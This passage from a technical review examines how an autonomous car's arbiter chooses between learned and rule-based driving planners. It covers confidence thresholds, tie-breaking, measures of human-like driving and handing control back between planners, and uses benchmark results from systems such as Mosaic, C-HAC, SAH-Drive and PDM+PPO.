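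On a congested three-lane motorway, the learned planner's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the rule-based planner's and 21 points higher than PPO's. Its average speed was 31 per cent above the rule-based planner's, and it changed lanes three and a half times as often. In one recorded run it overtook six vehicles in 15 seconds. In the truck emergency, its comfort reward was lower than the rule-based planner's, and its penalty for driving close to other vehicles was larger. Hu and colleagues' reward for driving at the speed limit is 1.5 per step, and the penalty for a collision is 20. About 13 steps at that speed therefore offset one collision penalty, although a crash that ends the run also loses any later rewards. A higher return would not show that the learned plan is clearly safer.

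### Switching on the spread of returns

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the confidence test to choose between two planners. The baseline planner in its system, C-HAC, learned from a human who took over when it drove badly. The second planner starts as a copy of the baseline and improves through reinforcement learning. Both are learned, so the baseline lacks the readable reasons that the policy relies on. The system is still relevant because the researchers compared switching with and without a confidence requirement.

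A network estimates not only the average return after each planner's action but also how widely the returns would vary. If *Q*<sub>r</sub> and *Q*<sub>g</sub> are the averages for the self-taught planner and the baseline, and *σ*<sub>r</sub> and *σ*<sub>g</sub> the standard deviations, the probability that the self-taught planner does better is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}}\right)$$

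where *Φ* gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The self-taught planner drives if *P* exceeds 0.85. Take the earlier advantage of 0.05 and suppose that the square root in the formula is 0.04. Then *P* is 0.89, so C-HAC would switch, whereas a 95 per cent test would keep the baseline.

Comparing how bad each mistake would be, as when choosing a default, can also guide the choice of threshold. Requiring a probability of 0.85 makes sense if wrongly following the learned plan is about 5.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping the baseline, and requiring 0.95 makes sense if it is 19 times as bad. Wrongly overtaking into oncoming traffic is surely far more than 19 times as bad as waiting a few seconds behind a cyclist.

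C-HAC's standard deviations describe how much returns vary from one drive to another, not how accurately the network estimates the average return. After a million drives, the average may be almost certain even though individual drives still vary a lot. In an unfamiliar scene, the network may predict a narrow spread because its training never included what can go wrong there. A training count like Zhou and colleagues' would help with unfamiliar scenes.

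The switching rules were compared in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. When the self-taught planner began to learn, performance fell by 70 per cent without any switching back to the baseline, by 50 per cent when the system chose the higher average, and by 20 per cent with the 0.85 threshold. This is the most direct evidence here that a confidence requirement works better than choosing the higher score, at least while one planner is still learning. The evidence on collisions is weaker. Choosing the higher average led to about 200 collisions in training, compared with 176 with the threshold, but the 176 is an average of three runs that varied by about 32.

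After training, C-HAC reached its destination in 91 per cent of test runs, compared with 83 per cent for the baseline, and its average number of crashes per run fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Li and colleagues also trained a vehicle for 100,000 steps on campus roads at Tianjin University, making ten decisions a second, with a person ready to take over. The vehicle completed the training route and drove a second one, where it passed obstacles and handled a busy junction.

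Li and colleagues also give a theorem meant to limit how far the combined system can fall below the baseline. It assumes that the variance of the returns never exceeds a cap. But with their threshold, the formula gives a guaranteed gain over the baseline that grows as the cap rises, which cannot be right because greater uncertainty cannot guarantee better driving. The switching rule requires a lead of only about 1.04 times the actual spread. That spread may be far smaller than the cap, so the cap cannot be used to prove a gain of that size. At most, the rule supports the claim that the combined system should do no worse than the baseline if the estimated returns are correct.

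### What happens to ties

Even without a margin, giving ties to the rule-based plan would change which planner drives most of the time. When Le Large and colleagues counted Mosaic's decisions on Val14, PDM-Closed had the higher score in 28.8 per cent of time steps and FlowDrive\* in 18.6 per cent. The scores were equal in the other 52.6 per cent, and Mosaic followed FlowDrive\* by design.

| | Mosaic, ties to the learned plan | Same scores, ties to the rule-based plan |
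|---|---|---|
| Rule-based plan drives | 28.8% | 81.4% |
| Learned plan drives | 71.2% | 18.6% |

If ties went to the rule-based plan instead, an engineer could read the reasons behind the car's plan in about four fifths of time steps, up from fewer than a third. Under Mosaic's scoring, the chosen plan would score just as well at the moment of each choice. Requiring the learned plan to win by a margin above zero would reduce the learned planner's share below 18.6 per cent.

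These shares would apply only if the same situations arose, which they would not. Once the car follows a different plan, it reaches a different position at a different speed, and both planners respond to that. Plans with equal scores can also differ, for example by passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Le Large and colleagues did not test Mosaic with the ties reversed, so the effect of reversing them on the driving score is unknown.

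A small margin would send close decisions to the rule-based planner, which would probably lower the average score very little on ordinary roads. In their test of the scoring weights, halving or doubling the weights for time to collision and progress changed Mosaic's reactive score by at most a third of a point, from 94.18 to 93.85. Different weights must reverse some close decisions, as they do for the cyclist, so those decisions probably have little effect on the average.

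A margin that is harmless on ordinary roads may cause problems in unusual scenes. At interPlan's accident sites, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each score zero alone, but Mosaic scores 29.80, presumably because it combines parts of both planners' driving. If some of the useful switches between planners happen when one plan scores only slightly higher than the other, the margin could block them and leave the car stuck behind the crash.

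## Measuring human-likeness and deciding what it may justify

The policy also requires the learned plan to be more human-like than the rule-based one, so the arbiter needs a score for human-likeness as well as for safety. Researchers use four main measures: distance from a recorded human drive, likelihood under a model of human driving, realism over many simulated drives, and ratings by people. These measures can give the same plan conflicting scores, and few work while the car is driving.

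### Distance from a recorded drive

The simplest measure compares a plan with the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. The average displacement error is the mean gap between the two:

$$ADE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - h_t\rVert$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the planned position at time step *t*, *h*<sub>t</sub> is the recorded position, and *T* is the number of time steps. Suppose the recorded driver stayed behind the cyclist at 15 km/h, while the plan passes at 40. After three seconds the plan is about 21 metres ahead of the recording, which is a large error even if many other drivers would have overtaken. The measure treats one driver's choice as the only human one. As Steiner, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*, point out, a plan that departs from the recording can still be valid, or even better.

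An arbiter cannot use this measure on the road, because no one has yet driven the scene in front of the car.

### Likelihood under a model of human driving

A model trained on human driving can estimate how likely a plan is without a recording of the present scene. Steiner and colleagues use one that predicts six possible futures for up to eight road users and gives each future a confidence. An arbiter could match each planner's plan to the nearest predicted future and compare the confidences.

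For example, when a car is approaching, the model might give the rule-based plan of following the cyclist a confidence of 0.6 and the learned plan of overtaking 0.2. The rule-based plan is then three times as likely. On an empty road the figures might be reversed, making overtaking the more human-like plan. The designer could set the margin as a ratio, for instance by requiring the learned plan to be at least twice as likely as the rule-based one.

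The model needs the car's intended route as input, because otherwise it would rate a right turn as improbable at a junction where most drivers go straight on. When Steiner and colleagues gave their model the route and destination, the average error of its closest prediction for the car fell by about 10 per cent. They tested the predictions against recordings, without the model driving the car, so the result does not show that an arbiter using these confidences would choose well.

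Likelihood is least reliable in unusual scenes. According to Hallgarten and colleagues, driving datasets rarely, if ever, include vehicles that have crashed into each other. A model trained on such data has little basis for estimating what people do at an accident site, which is where PDM-Closed most needs help.

If the model and the learned planner were trained on the same recordings, the model will tend to favour that planner's plans, including those that reflect its bad habits, and the second condition of the policy will add little to the first. A designer could reduce the overlap by training the model on recordings from different drivers or cities.

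### Realism over many simulated drives

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition for simulated road users and defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. A simulator therefore has to reproduce the range of things people do, in roughly the right proportions.

For each recorded scene, the simulator generates 32 possible futures, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains. The evaluation software then uses those futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is. If a car's speed falls in the same range as the recorded speed in 24 of them, the recorded speed gets a probability of about 0.75. If it does so in only two, the probability is about 0.06.

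The software repeats this for nine features, which *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) sorts into three groups. The first covers movement, such as speed and acceleration, and the second covers interaction, such as distance to other road users and time to collision. The third covers the map, such as leaving the road, and has included running traffic lights since 2025. Collisions count more than most features in the final score.

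This score rates a planner as a whole. It can help engineers decide which learned planner to install, but an arbiter cannot use it to choose between two plans, because calculating it requires a recording of what happened next.

### Ratings by people

Waymo has also published a test based on human judgement. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 20-second driving segments, all showing rare situations such as a cyclist losing control or furniture on the road. In each rated segment, trained raters picked the moment when the car had to make a decision. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible trajectories for that moment, software cut these to about a dozen, and the raters scored three of them.

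Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses two for a safety problem, a broken traffic law or a late reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if several faults occur together.

A new plan then gets the score of a rated trajectory that it closely follows. At speeds above 40 km/h, "closely" means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Outside that box the score falls quickly:

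$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max(e-1,\;0)}$$

where *e* is the plan's error divided by the permitted error, in whichever direction is worse. A plan 1.25 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 scores 5.6 at the three-second mark. The software takes the best match among the three trajectories, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4. Following and overtaking can therefore both score well, which a comparison with one recording does not allow.

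Among 19 planners entered in Waymo's challenge, ratings and average displacement error were only loosely related. One planner, HMVLM, was rated near the top, although many others stayed closer to the recorded path. The recordings also mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so a low error doesn't always mean that a plan is close to what a human drove.

The raters applied a checklist that includes safety and the law. Their scores therefore measure driving that people approve of, which may differ from how people usually drive. The raters were not passengers, so the scores do not measure how comfortable a ride would feel.

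Ratings can influence what the car does even though no one can rate a plan in a tenth of a second. Poutine, a planner built on a language model, used the rating score as a reward during training. It scored 7.99, the highest of the six planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. A designer could also train a model to predict ratings and run it in the arbiter.

| Measure | What it needs | What it scores | Usable on board |
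|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A human recording of the same scene | One plan | No |
| Likelihood | A model of human driving | One plan | Yes |
| Realism | Recorded futures and 32 simulations per scene | A planner | No |
| Ratings | Trajectories that people have scored | One plan | Only through a model that predicts ratings |

Mosaic's score has no term for human-likeness, and Le Large and colleagues note that the score has to work without recorded trajectories. An arbiter following the policy would need to add such a term, and likelihood is the most practical choice.

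### Why matching a recording is not the same as driving well

nuPlan's open-loop score is a distance measure. It combines errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and a planner gets zero for a scenario if its error exceeds a threshold. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues compared this score with the closed-loop scores on Val14 and found that planners good at one were often poor at the other:

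| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule-based, with learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

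PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives only the centreline and the car's own movement over the past two seconds, with no information about other road users. It still matched human recordings better than any other planner in the table. Most recorded drivers stay in their lane and change speed gradually, so a planner can predict them well without detecting the car in front. When PDM-Open controls the car, its small errors add up and it can leave the road. Wang and colleagues list a somewhat higher score for it in non-reactive traffic, 53.53, and 54.24 in reactive traffic.

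Changing one number in a rule-based planner can produce the same conflict. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 metre per second squared to 0.1, its plans matched the recordings more closely and its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but it drove worse and its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

PDM-Hybrid gets high scores on both by treating the two halves of the problem separately. It takes PDM-Closed's plan and adds a learned correction, but only to positions more than two seconds ahead:

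$$w_t^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} w_t^{\text{closed}} & \text{if } t \le 2 \\ w_t^{\text{closed}} + \text{correction}_t & \text{if } t > 2 \end{cases}$$

where *w*<sub>t</sub> is the planned position *t* seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the correction never reaches the steering. The open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84, while the non-reactive closed-loop score moves only from 92.84 to 92.77 and the reactive score from 92.12 to 92.11. By the open-loop measure PDM-Hybrid is much more human-like than PDM-Closed, but the car drives in the same way.

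An arbiter that scored human-likeness over the whole plan could make the same mistake, favouring a plan for a human-like ending that the car will replace long before reaching it. Dauner and colleagues suggest judging human-likeness over a short period, such as two seconds. That would solve this problem, but the first two seconds of an overtake may show how the car pulls out without showing how it returns to its lane.

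The two scores do not always conflict. The learned planners in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and FlowDrive has since scored 91 and 85 in the closed-loop tests. Karnchanachari and colleagues found the same conflict with other planners and attribute it to situations missing from the training data. Better training can prevent some of these problems, but a high open-loop score alone is still poor evidence that a learned plan should override a rule-based one.

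### Why the human recording fails on interPlan

Replaying the recorded human drive gets a perfect open-loop score by definition, but it scores 14.76 on interPlan, less than half of IDM's score.

The recording fails there because it cannot respond to anything Hallgarten and colleagues added. The replayed car follows its old path into the traffic cones and parked vehicles. In the lane-change scenarios, it keeps to its original route even when the new destination is three lanes away. When a jaywalking pedestrian steps out, it brakes only if the original driver happened to brake at that point.

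The driver who made the recording would presumably have steered around the cones. A measure of human-likeness therefore has to estimate what people would do in the current scene, and a model can only do that well if it was trained on similar scenes.

### The case for human-like driving

People who share the road with the car have to guess what it will do next. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, 14 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared, as hard as Mosaic's emergency stop. It stops in 12 metres, so the driver behind has 26 metres in which to stop. If that driver takes a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 30 metres and the cars collide. If the driver expected the stop, perhaps because of a red light, and braked at the same moment as the front car, 16 metres would be enough. A car that brakes where people expect it to should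 therefore be hit from behind less often.

An experiment with self-play, in which a model learns by driving among copies of itself, gives some evidence that human-like driving fits better with human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their model 1 point for reaching a destination and took away 1 for colliding or leaving the road. This reward doesn't favour human habits, so a model trained with it can learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if that works among its copies.

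They then trained a second version that also had to stay close to human behaviour. They first fitted a small imitation model to 30 minutes of recorded driving. While the second version learned, the training software compared its choices with the imitation model's and added a penalty for the difference:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here *τ* gives the probabilities that the imitation model assigns to each possible next action, *π* gives those that the planner in training assigns, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two sets are. Training minimises the total, and the constant *λ* sets how much weight this difference has in it.

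The test used 10,000 scenes from Waymo recordings that the planners had not trained on. The planner controlled one car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The comparison included SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving:

| Planner | Human driving data | Realism score | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
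| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. It also reduced the share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enough to substantially raise the risk of serious injury, from 23 to 2 per cent. The planner kept a greater distance, stopped cutting in and gave way at junctions. It took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone.

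This is good evidence that some human data can make a self-taught planner safer around recorded traffic. It is weaker evidence that other drivers could predict the car, because the replayed drivers did not predict anything. Montali and colleagues warn that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones because they never change course for anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested 200 especially difficult scenes, where the at-fault collision rate for planners trained with the human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

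The results do not show fewer rear-end collisions either. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6 per cent for self-play alone, 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of human data, and 0.6 per cent with 30 hours. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the version with 30 minutes of data drives more slowly than self-play alone, and the replayed vehicles behind it cannot brake. A test of rear-end risk needs drivers behind the car who react as people do, with realistic delays.

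Passenger comfort is a weaker reason than predictability to measure human-likeness, because a car can measure comfort directly from acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A plan that resembles human driving may still be uncomfortable. Wang and colleagues found that FlowDrive's raw plans were sometimes jerky, especially during strong sideways manoeuvres, and added a smoothing step to FlowDrive\*. Predictability is a better argument for the policy's second condition because the car has no direct measure of it.

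### The case against it

Picking the planner with the highest realism score in the self-play comparison would have meant picking SMART, which had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the planner trained with 30 minutes of human data. More human data did not raise the self-play planner's realism score above 0.725. Much of the benefit of human-likeness may therefore come from ruling out strange driving, and little from matching human driving as closely as possible.

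The realism score also has a different purpose. A simulator should include drivers who speed and follow too closely, because engineers need to test against the drivers found on real roads, but a car that carries passengers should not copy them. A likelihood measure will also rate a plan that obeys the speed limit as less human-like if most people on that road exceed it.

In FlowDrive\*, obeying the speed limit can conflict directly with matching the recorded driving. To enforce the limit, the planner moves the planned positions back along the path until the speed is legal, and each such correction makes the plan less like the recordings.

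Stop signs are another example, since many drivers slow to walking pace at an empty junction without stopping. Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta, a driver assistance system, had a "rolling stop" feature that let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States over the feature and disabled it with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature. Although the feature copied a common habit under conditions meant to keep it safe, Tesla had to remove it because the law requires a full stop.

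Mosaic's score would not penalize a rolling stop. It has no term for stop signs, and at an empty junction the time to collision is the same whether or not the car stops. The rolling plan would score higher because it makes more progress, and adding a term for human-likeness could increase its lead. The policy studied here would not allow the override, since rolling through is not clearly safer than stopping. That protection depends on the safety condition, because the rolling stop would satisfy the human-likeness condition.

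Human-like driving can also be more or less assertive, depending on which planner it is compared with. Self-play alone produced a planner that threaded through narrow gaps, and human data made it more patient. PDM-Closed waits behind obstacles that most people would drive around, so a more human-like plan would often be bolder. Boldness helps if it gets the car past a parked van, but not if it produces a turn like the one in Berlin that forced a cyclist to swerve, even if local drivers often make such turns.

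### What human-likeness may decide

Safety and traffic law should come first in any design. The arbiter would reject plans that fail the safety check, then plans that break the law, allowing for legal exceptions such as passing an obstruction through the oncoming lane. Human-likeness could then be a required condition, a tie-breaker or one term in a weighted score:

| Learned plan, compared with the rule-based plan | Required condition | Tie-breaker | Weighted score |
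|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safer, less human-like | Rule-based | Learned | Depends on the weights |
| Equally safe, more human-like | Rule-based | Learned | Learned, if all else is equal |
| Slightly less safe, much more human-like | Rule-based | Rule-based | Depends on the weights |

The policy requires a learned plan to be human-like before it can override the rule-based one. This prevents any override that people might find strange, even when the strange manoeuvre is the safe one. In the truck emergency that Hu and colleagues simulated, the learned planner avoided every collision, while the rule-based planner usually crashed. If few recorded drivers had reacted as the learned planner did, a likelihood measure could block the override and cause a crash. A designer should therefore waive the human-likeness requirement whenever the rule-based plan fails the safety check and the learned plan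 passes.

A weaker condition would block only plans that almost no human driver would choose. The learned plan could be less human-like than the rule-based one, as long as its likelihood did not fall below a fixed minimum. The self-play results fit this version best, since a small amount of human data removed much of the dangerous driving, while matching human driving more closely brought no clear benefit. This condition would still need the same exception for emergencies, and the minimum would have to be low enough to allow sensible plans in scenes that were rare in training.

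As a tie-breaker, human-likeness could never outweigh a difference in safety, but it might decide very often, since Mosaic's two planners tied in more than half of all time steps. If it favoured the learned planner in those ties, the car's decisions would lose most of the readability that comes from giving ties to the rule-based plan. Human-likeness makes more sense as a tie-breaker among several rule-based proposals, because an engineer can read the reasons for each one.

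A weighted score is the riskiest choice, because human-likeness can then make up for lost safety. Suppose a designer adds human-likeness to Mosaic's formula with a weight of 3. A plan that scores 0.5 higher for human-likeness gains 1.5 points, more than the 1.4 points it would lose by cutting the time to collision by 0.6 seconds. To prevent this, the arbiter could first require the learned plan to be at least as safe as the rule-based one, or to pass a non-inferiority test with a small tolerance. Only then would it weigh human-likeness against progress and comfort.

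## Switching between planners and handing control back

The policy studied here covers only overrides on merit, which replace an acceptable rule-based plan with a better learned one. It does not cover overrides of necessity, which happen when the rule-based planner has no acceptable plan. If a van has broken down in the car's lane, for example, PDM-Closed stops behind it. Standing still is very safe, so a learned plan that drives around the van is unlikely to be clearly safer, and the car could wait there until the van is moved. A working arbiter therefore also needs a rule for overrides of necessity and another for handing control back afterwards.

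### Overriding only when the rules have no plan

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, combine PDM-Closed with a learned planner that takes over only from necessity. They call the combination PDM+PPO, after proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method they used for the learned part. At each step, PDM-Closed generates and scores its 15 proposals as usual. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the score of proposal *i*, the learned planner drives only if

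$$\max_{i=1,\dots,15} c_i = 0$$

A proposal scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or fails to make progress. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one, even if the learned plan is better. PDM+PPO would probably stay behind the slow cyclist, because following still makes progress. Behind the van, every proposal comes to a halt and scores zero, so the learned planner takes over.

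The arbiter still checks the learned planner's actions. It simulates the planner's eight highest-rated actions, out of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, for one second each and scores them for collisions, progress, comfort and lane-keeping. The car carries out the best one. Simulating further ahead gave worse results in busy scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the fixed forecast, which ignores how other drivers respond to the car and so favours overly cautious actions. But with a one-second simulation, the arbiter can approve an action that makes a later collision unavoidable, because at 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres in that time and needs 24 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared.

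The main test used 1,000 scenes from Waymo recordings, selected for dense traffic and crossing paths. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its destination. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. Other vehicles either followed the IDM or replayed their recorded movements:

| | PDM-Closed | Learned planner alone | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
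| IDM traffic: score | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| IDM traffic: reached destination | 24.8% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| IDM traffic: at-fault collisions | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Replayed traffic: score | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Replayed traffic: reached destination | 21.2% | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Replayed traffic: at-fault collisions | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.6% |

In IDM traffic, the combination is safer than either planner alone and reaches its destination far more often than PDM-Closed. In replayed traffic, it causes nearly five times as many collisions as PDM-Closed but scores twice as high, because about three more scenes end at the destination for each additional scene with an at-fault collision. Under a policy that puts safety first, that trade would not be an improvement.

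The 14.6 per cent probably overstates the danger on a real road, because replayed vehicles never make room. PDM-Closed also avoids some collisions by waiting. Even so, the necessity rule hands over control in the scenes that are hardest for the rules, and the learned planner was not reliable in those scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues trained it among copies of itself. In the same 1,000 scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 0.5 per cent among copies and 4 per cent in IDM traffic.

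The training reward covered collisions, leaving the road and reaching the destination, but not comfort, keeping to a lane or avoiding reverse gear. A collision at 5 metres per second subtracted one point, and reaching the destination added one. The one-second check adds comfort and lane-keeping afterwards, but the combination still scored only 46 out of 100 for comfort in IDM traffic, compared with 91 for PDM-Closed. The simulator also had no traffic lights or stop signs, so the learned planner never learned to stop for them, and the Waymo scenes could not show whether an override would run a red light.

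The gains on nuPlan were small. PDM+PPO scored 92.5 on Val14's reactive test and 43.2 on interPlan, compared with 92.1 and 41.7 for PDM-Closed. nuPlan runs too slowly for the one-second simulations, so the car carried out the learned planner's most likely action without running them. On interPlan, PDM+PPO had fewer collisions but made no more progress along the route.

How often a learned plan needs to override a rule-based one depends on the rule-based planner. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of unusual scenes partly measure PDM-Closed's inability to leave its path. It reports that its own planner, RAD, which can replan its route, clearly outperforms both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. Some overrides may seem necessary only because the rule-based planner lacks a lane-change rule.

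### SAH-Drive, step by step

SAH-Drive (Scenario-Aware Hybrid), which Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, built from PDM-Closed and a small diffusion planner, mixes merit and necessity. It scores both planners with a formula close to nuPlan's own and then chooses as follows:

1. Two thresholds sort each planner's score into poor, ordinary or excellent.
2. If one score is poor and the other is not, the planner with the better score drives.
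3. If both scores are poor, the learned planner drives.
4. If neither score is poor, a running memory of past performance decides.
5. If the rule-based planner's score stays excellent for a set number of runs, control returns to it.

The memory keeps a weight for each planner and updates it with a formula adapted from neuroscience, where it describes how connections between nerve cells strengthen or weaken. If *s* is the planner's latest score and *s*<sub>1</sub> the threshold for excellent, the weight changes by

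$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A^{+}\, e^{-1/(\tau^{+}(s-s_1))} & \text{if } s > s_1 \\ -A^{-}\, e^{-1/(\tau^{-}(s_1-s))} & \text{if } s < s_1 \end{cases}$$

where the constants *A* and *τ* control the size of the change. Suppose that the threshold is 0.8, both values of *A* are 1 and both values of *τ* are 10. A score of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the weight, and a score of 0.6 subtracts 0.61. A score of 0.81 adds almost nothing, so small fluctuations around the threshold don't change which planner drives. The formula compares each planner with the threshold and never directly with the other planner. A planner with a good record can therefore keep control even when its present plan is the worse of the two.

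The system also gives the learned planner control when that planner has scored badly several times in a row. Fan and colleagues noticed that the car was usually stuck behind another vehicle when this happened, so they call this state "trapped" and let the learned planner keep looking for a way out.

SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan, ten points more than Mosaic, and Fan and colleagues also tested each of its planners alone:

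| interPlan scenarios | Rule-based planner alone | Learned planner alone | SAH-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Construction zones | 18 | 79 | 72 |
| Accident sites | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 29 | 44 | 47 |
| Edging around parked vehicles | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| Overtaking | 9 | 74 | 78 |
| Lane changes, light traffic | 62 | 59 | 64 |
| Lane changes, medium traffic | 62 | 63 | 63 |
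| Lane changes, heavy traffic | 63 | 57 | 63 |

The learned planner accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the rules, scoring 62 without any switching. Switching adds two points, which is less than two of the 80 scenarios are worth. That difference may not mean much, since Fan and colleagues list PDM-Closed at 42 in one comparison and their rule-based variant at 40 in another. The score also depends heavily on the size of the neural network. Halving its internal width lowered the score to 53, and doubling it lowered the score to 56.

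In ablations of its switching rules, SAH-Drive scored 58 with only the score thresholds, 43 with only the rules for repeated excellent or poor scores, and 62 with only the memory. The memory of past performance was therefore a better guide than thresholds applied to the latest score alone, though it did no better than leaving the learned planner in charge throughout.

On ordinary roads, SAH-Drive scored 90 on Val14's reactive test, below the 92 that PDM-Closed scores alone. The loss was much larger when Fan and colleagues replaced the diffusion planner with other learned planners. PDM-Closed scored 79 when combined with Pluto and 78 when combined with PlanTF, each only one point higher than the learned planner scored alone. Switching between planners therefore lost 13 or 14 points compared with always using PDM-Closed. SAH-Drive lets an ordinary learned plan drive without showing that it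 beats the rule-based one, so these results are strong evidence for requiring proof that the learned plan is better before each override.

Fan and colleagues also measured how long each planner drove in two example scenes. The learned planner drove for about one second (6.7 per cent) of a 15-second trip straight through a junction, and for 13 seconds (43 per cent) of a 30-second overtaking scene. Some of SAH-Drive's planning steps took around a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, so it would need an earlier plan that is still safe to follow.

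### When both plans are poor

Fan and colleagues give control to the learned planner when both scores are poor so that it can "seek opportunities". This makes sense behind the broken-down van, where the rule-based plan is poor because the car makes no progress and PDM-Closed can't change that. The learned planner might find a gap a few seconds later.

But a plan can score zero either because it stands still or because it would hit a pedestrian. If someone steps into the road and both plans score zero because of a predicted collision, SAH-Drive lets the learned planner continue. Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, instead makes an emergency stop if both plans fail the collision check.

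A poor score for the learned plan is also no evidence that it is better than the rule-based plan. The scene may be one that neither planner can handle, and a learned planner's training is least useful in unfamiliar scenes. Diffusion-ES, the planner on which Fan and colleagues based SAH-Drive, scored 13 in interPlan's jaywalking scenes because it hit pedestrians who appeared suddenly. SAH-Drive scored 47 in those scenes, no better than the 48 that the same comparison lists for PDM-Closed.

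The arbiter should therefore record why each plan scored badly:

| Why both plans are poor | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Both predict a collision | Brake, or follow a stored plan that has already passed the safety check |
| Neither makes progress, but waiting is safe | Wait, and use a learned plan only if it passes the safety check |
| The learned plan predicts a collision and the rule-based plan makes no progress | Wait |

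Under this distinction, when an override is necessary, the learned plan doesn't have to be safer than standing still, but it still has to be safe. When waiting is dangerous, such as just beyond a bend on a fast road, the arbiter has to compare the danger of moving with the danger of staying.

### Why choosing afresh at each step can fail

An arbiter that compares the plans ten times a second can switch between them just as often. In the cyclist example, Mosaic's formula puts the overtake only 0.007 ahead of following. If the rider speeds up slightly, the order reverses, and it reverses again when the rider slows down. The car would begin to pull out, steer back and pull out again, and a driver behind could not tell what it was about to do. Mosaic's formula does not prevent this because its score does not favour the planner already in control.

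Similar problems occur within a single planner. *Closing the Loop* (2025), a study of how prediction models affect driving, gives an example where the forecasts switch between different behaviours. The planner switches with them, which makes the driving jerky and sometimes keeps the planner's calculations from settling on a solution. *Not All History Helps* (2026) found that successive plans from a learned planner called MomAD drifted apart over three planning cycles. The paper's own method, StableDrive, reuses earlier plans only while they still fit the traffic, and its plans stayed closer together than MomAD's. Always repeating the last plan would not work, because the car sometimes has good reason to change it.

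Changing plans halfway through a manoeuvre is more dangerous than weaving. Suppose the car is level with the cyclist at 40 km/h, partly in the oncoming lane, when the learned plan loses its lead and control returns to PDM-Closed, which can only follow the cyclist's lane. The car can't steer back while the cyclist is beside it, so it has to finish the pass or drop behind first.

Finishing the overtake is quicker than abandoning it. The car gains about 7 metres on the cyclist every second, so it is 10 metres ahead after 1.4 seconds. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, it stops after 2.8 seconds, still about 4 metres ahead, and then has to wait another 3.3 seconds for the cyclist to pass and get 10 metres ahead. That keeps the car in the oncoming lane for about six seconds, more than four times as long as finishing. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared reduces this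 only to about four seconds.

Nothing in PDM+PPO prevents control from returning to the rule-based planner too early. The learned planner loses control as soon as one rule-based proposal scores above zero, which might happen while the car is still moving around an obstacle. This may be one reason the combination reached its destination less often than the learned planner alone, though PDM-Closed's generally cautious driving could also explain the difference. SAH-Drive's memory makes switching less frequent, but a single poor score from the learned planner can still return control to the rule-based planner immediately, wherever the car is.

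### Thresholds, holding times and safe exits

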